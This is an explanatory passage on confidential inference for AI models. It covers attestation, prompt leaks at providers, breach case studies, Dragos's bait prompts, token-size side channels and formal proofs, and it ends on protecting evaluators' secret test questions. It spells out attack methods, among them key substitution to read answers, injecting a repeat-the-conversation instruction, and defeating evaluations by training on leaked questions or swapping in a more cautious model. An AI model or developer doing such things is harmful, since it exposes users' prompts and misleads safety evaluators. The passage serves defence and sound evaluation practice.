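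A service can run the right weights and still give altered answers. The security company Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that prompts take between sellers of inference and found one seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). A hash of the weights would not reveal these tokens. The image also has to fix any hidden instructions and generation settings, or the quote has to include them.

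### Who can change the service or look inside it

Inference software changes often, so a client cannot rely on one measurement for long. The client usually accepts any image on a signed list, and whoever holds the signing key can add an image that records prompts. An attestation quote identifies the running image but not who could replace it. A service can require several people to sign each release, and can publish each image some days before using it. The delay gives reviewers time, but it also holds back urgent security fixes.

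The hardware reports whether debugging is on in the CVM and whether the GPU is in devtools mode, but not whether the software itself provides other ways in. According to Miller, the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the intruder came in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic. Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

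A quote exposes such a bypass if the operator turns it on through a setting in the measured image, because the measurement changes and a careful client refuses to connect. If the software instead reads the setting from an unmeasured file after it starts, the quote looks normal. A customer who buys through a reseller and checks no quote gets no warning in either case.

### What leaves the protected machine

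A service sends data out in the course of normal work, though reviewers tend to look first for code that writes prompts to disk. If the model searches the web, the search company receives a query that may repeat part of the prompt. The Hacker News reports that one large US provider was still fetching a secret link more than two months after Dragos included it in a single request to the provider's search function.

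Many providers also screen prompts for abuse. A filter inside the CVM can block a request without exposing it, but if the provider sends flagged prompts to human reviewers, those prompts leave the CVM by design. Billing requires an account and a token count, which reveal when and how heavily a customer uses the service. Error reports and performance monitoring data may contain fragments of text. The most useful evidence is a measured network rule that blocks all connections except those on a short list. Attestation can confirm that the rule is in place, but not what the permitted recipients do with the data.

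Encryption can fail at this boundary too. Venice passes encrypted prompts to protected machines, but the key for encrypting the answer travels outside the encryption, in a header that Venice's server rewrites on every request. Miller explains that an insider, or an intruder on that server, could substitute their own key and read the answers. KTibow, the security researcher who reported the flaw, added that an attacker could insert an instruction to repeat the whole conversation. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem.

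Even a correctly encrypted answer leaks its size. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it. Suppose a medical assistant completes the sentence "The growth is" with either " benign" or " malignant". Counting the space, the first token has seven characters and the second has ten. If the service sends each token in its own message, someone watching the network can subtract the fixed overhead from the message's size and tell which token was sent. Real answers are harder to infer, but in 2025 Microsoft researchers showed, with an attack called Whisper Leak, that packet sizes and timings were often enough to identify a conversation's topic.

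Padding every message to the same size hides their original lengths. At 32 bytes per token, a 500-token answer would take 16 kilobytes instead of about 2, which hardly matters on a modern connection. The observer could still count and time the messages. Sending tokens in groups at regular intervals hides more, but makes the answer appear less smoothly. An attestation quote can show that the measured software includes padding, but testing the service from outside is simpler and also catches mistakes.

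### What the code does after it loads

A measurement taken at loading reveals little about later events, as the break-in at NEAR AI shows. The company's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program that served the models inside the TEE, and on 8 November could have observed requests in progress on one inference server, including confidential ones. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users from a separate system.

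Miller traces the attack through two weaknesses. SGLang has an administrative function for updating weights that can execute incoming data as code. An administrator can protect it with a password, but NEAR AI's configuration did not set one. The second weakness is a bug in the company's own proxy that let an outside request reach the function.

The configuration was public, and a reviewer had noticed part of the problem. In August, teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, recorded that SGLang's control functions required no password. In September it noted that only the proxy protected those functions from the internet. It missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Throughout the attack, the launch measurement would still have matched the approved image.

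Run-time attestation is meant to cover this period by reporting which paths a program takes. Researchers have worked on this for years on ordinary processors, under the name control-flow attestation. The verifier first maps which blocks of the program's instructions may follow which. A trusted measuring tool on the machine then records the program's jumps as it runs, and the verifier checks for jumps the map does not allow.

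*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly employed at NVIDIA, extended this to programs that use both a CPU and a GPU. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and recording each one would produce far too much data. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore makes one record per warp, and makes separate records only when the threads take different branches.

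Watching the CPU and the GPU separately would miss some attacks, such as making the CPU start a genuine GPU program at the wrong moment. In one of the researchers' examples, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another approved model that reports "no obstacle" for most inputs, while both processors follow permitted paths. WarpGuard therefore also records which point in the CPU program started each GPU program, and with what settings, and compares this with a list of permitted combinations.

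The researchers reproduced a published attack in which an oversized input overflows an array in a GPU program and overwrites the program's return address. Checking the GPU program when it loads does not reveal the attack, because the file is unmodified, but WarpGuard detected the illegal jump.

WarpGuard is still far from protecting a hosted language model. Lindenmeier and colleagues tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices, using standard benchmarks and eight inference workloads, and describe the slowdown as moderate. The design relies on a trusted operating system, GPU driver and CUDA, so in a CVM the launch evidence would still have to cover all three. It also does not cover attacks that inject new code, although NVIDIA GPUs cannot mark memory as data only.

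Control-flow attestation might not have caught the NEAR AI intruder either. SGLang is written largely in Python, and the interpreter can run a malicious Python script without leaving its own permitted paths. Control-flow attestation also doesn't help against a program written to record prompts, because the program follows its permitted paths when it records them.

### Five designs compared

| Design | Hardware | How outsiders can check the software | Main gap |
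|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Model Vault | Intel or AMD CVMs with NVIDIA GPUs | Attestation reports; Cohere plans to publish the source | Until then, a match shows only that Cohere approved the software |
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD CVMs with NVIDIA GPUs | Image hashes in an outside log; audits by NCC Group and Trail of Bits | The link between the quote and the connection, which researchers still consider vulnerable |
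| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 design | CVMs with various accelerators | Each party builds the program from the same source | It is a design, so users have no service to attest |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips | Every production image in a public log, with copies for researchers | Apple makes the chips, writes the software and certifies both |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's TPU chips with AMD CVMs | An audit by NCC Group | Google as a whole organisation could still defeat the protection |

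Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added its encrypted tier in September 2026. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) quotes Manoj Govindassamy, who directs Cohere's inference service, as saying that every inference returns an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens once, when the machine starts, or for every request. A report returned with the answer arrives too late to protect the prompt, so the customer's software should check a report before sending anything.

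Cohere has registered its reference values with Intel Trust Authority. Intel can confirm that a machine matches the configuration Cohere approved, but this doesn't show whether the approved software keeps prompts. For that reason, Cohere plans to open the full serving code to independent auditors. Each Model Vault deployment serves a single customer, which at least removes the risk of leaks between customers on the same machine.

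Meta uses Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and audits of the system show some limits of outside review. In its audit, Trail of Bits missed the relay attack described earlier. An audit also applies only to the version the auditors saw, so the user has to know whether the image in the log today is that version.

Apple's design, first described in 2024, answers more of the questions in the first table than the others do, but it has the drawback that Apple controls every layer. A user's device encrypts each request to servers whose measurements appear in the public log. Those servers have no remote command line and can record only predefined types of log entry. An outside company relays the requests so that Apple does not see the user's network address.

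Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. NCC Group audited the service and found that the timing of messages through its address-hiding relay could identify users under some conditions. Google rated this risk as low. The auditors concluded that the system limits the exposure of user data well unless Google, as an organisation, decides otherwise, so it protects users more from a rogue employee than from the company.

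OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to Miller. Users will be able to ask the same questions about it.

### Two million prompts with bait

Many providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts or answers after handling a request. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that Dragos tried to test such promises from outside. Between July and November, the company sent AI providers about two million prompts, each containing a web link and login details that appeared nowhere else. If anyone opened the link or tried the login, Dragos knew which prompt they had read.

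The bait exposed breaches at three inference providers, none of which had known about them. The Hacker News describes the largest breach. Over a few short periods in late October, Dragos sent the provider about two hundred Amazon cloud keys, each in a single request. The intruder stole every request, including some that the provider rejected before a model ran, so the copying must have happened where requests first arrived, not on the GPU servers. In some cases the intruder tried the keys within hours.

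Prompts have also leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, individuals offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected the prompts. A separate routing service forwarded some of its customers' traffic to that marketplace without telling those customers.

A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained. In one case, somebody posted a prompt's secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link to the provider, so the person must have read a stored copy of the prompt.

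MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, acknowledged on 24 November that its security system had saved links from prompts and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a digest of the incidents, MiniMax says it has turned the system off for the affected routes, deleted the links, and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it examined.

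OpenRouter, a gateway that distributes customers' requests among many providers, responded by dropping three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that it also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each offering one model from one provider. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so the total does not measure how many endpoints broke a zero-retention promise. There was no sign of a breach at OpenRouter itself.

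According to Miller, the dropped providers were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala sells only TEE-based inference, and such providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so its presence among the three is awkward for confidential computing. But one case is too few to show that such providers are less secure than others.

Attestation would have helped with some of these failures, provided that the client checked the evidence and encrypted the prompt to a key in the quote:

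| Failure | Would attestation have revealed or prevented it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder copies requests as they arrive | It would have left the intruder with ciphertext, unless the machine that received the requests decrypted them before they reached the CVM |
| A marketplace seller records prompts | Yes, because the seller could not supply a valid quote for approved software |
| A router forwards traffic secretly | The client would not necessarily learn of the detour, but the router could not read the prompt |
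| A provider's security system opens links | Yes, if the system runs outside the TEE; if it is in the approved image, only a review of the source would reveal it |
| Phala's server runs in bypass mode | Only if the bypass changes something that the client checks |
| An intruder exploits a bug in NEAR AI's approved software | No, because the measurement stays the same |

Bait and attestation complement each other. A client can check an attestation quote before sending a prompt, whereas bait reveals a leak only after it happens, and only if the thief uses the bait. But bait can also expose leaks caused by bugs in approved software, and it requires no cooperation from the provider.

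### Proving that software cannot keep a prompt

A reviewer can overlook a line of code that writes prompts to a log, as the volunteers' record shows. But a formal proof, under stated assumptions, covers every possible run of a program. Kang presents two such proofs under the name Confine.

The first, Verity, covers a purpose-built service that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. It proves that each successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the service sends the answer only through the requesting client's encrypted channel. Ordinary memory protection does not guarantee this. Suppose Alice asks about her medical records and the service later reuses the same KV cache for Bob. If the program reads a leftover entry, Bob's answer may depend on Alice's text, even though the program never reads outside its own memory.

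The second, Bastion, takes an existing program, llama2.c, and proves that the compiled version cannot create, alter or delete a file. Llama2.c is a small program for running Llama 2 models, and its source is left unchanged. It can write output only to one private channel, whatever weights it loads, as long as they have the layout of the 7-billion-weight model. The program that reads from that channel could still store the answer, so it needs its own proof or review.

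Attestation provides evidence, which the proofs cannot, that a distant machine is running the proved program. These methods are hard to apply at scale, however. NVIDIA tested its confidential mode with a model more than 600 times as large as Qwen3-0.6B, served by SGLang on top of CUDA's closed-source components, and outsiders cannot prove much about code they cannot read. For large services, a more realistic near-term use of these methods is to prove properties of the small programs at the boundary, such as the proxy that decrypts prompts and the part that controls network access.

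### Keeping test questions secret from the model's owner

Outside evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that obtains the questions can train on them, and later scores may then measure memory instead of ability. Kang lists safety auditors with private benchmarks among those who must now take an inference provider's word. The developer also wants to keep its weights secret, so neither side wants to hand its material to the other.

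An attested machine could hold both a developer's model weights and an evaluator's private test questions. Suppose the evaluator has 500 questions. The evaluator and the developer first agree on a test program, then each build it separately and compare measurements. The developer's key broker releases the weights to a machine with that measurement, and the evaluator encrypts the questions to the same machine. The program runs the test and sends the answers only to the evaluator. Network rules in the image block every other connection.

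For this arrangement, evaluators should settle several points that an ordinary customer might leave open:

- The quote should include the hash of the weights, and the evaluator should be able to compare it with the hash of the model that the public uses. Otherwise the developer could submit a more cautious model for the test.
- The developer's abuse filters would probably flag questions about weapons or hacking, and might store them. They have to run inside the machine or be off.
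- If another company's model grades the answers, that company will see text that may reveal the questions. The grader needs to be in the attested machine too.
- The developer should not have physical access to the server, because the memory attacks described earlier could expose the questions.

The evaluator could also use Dragos's method and put unique links in a few of the questions. A visit to one of those links would show that the questions had leaked, although a lack of visits would not prove that the questions had stayed private.
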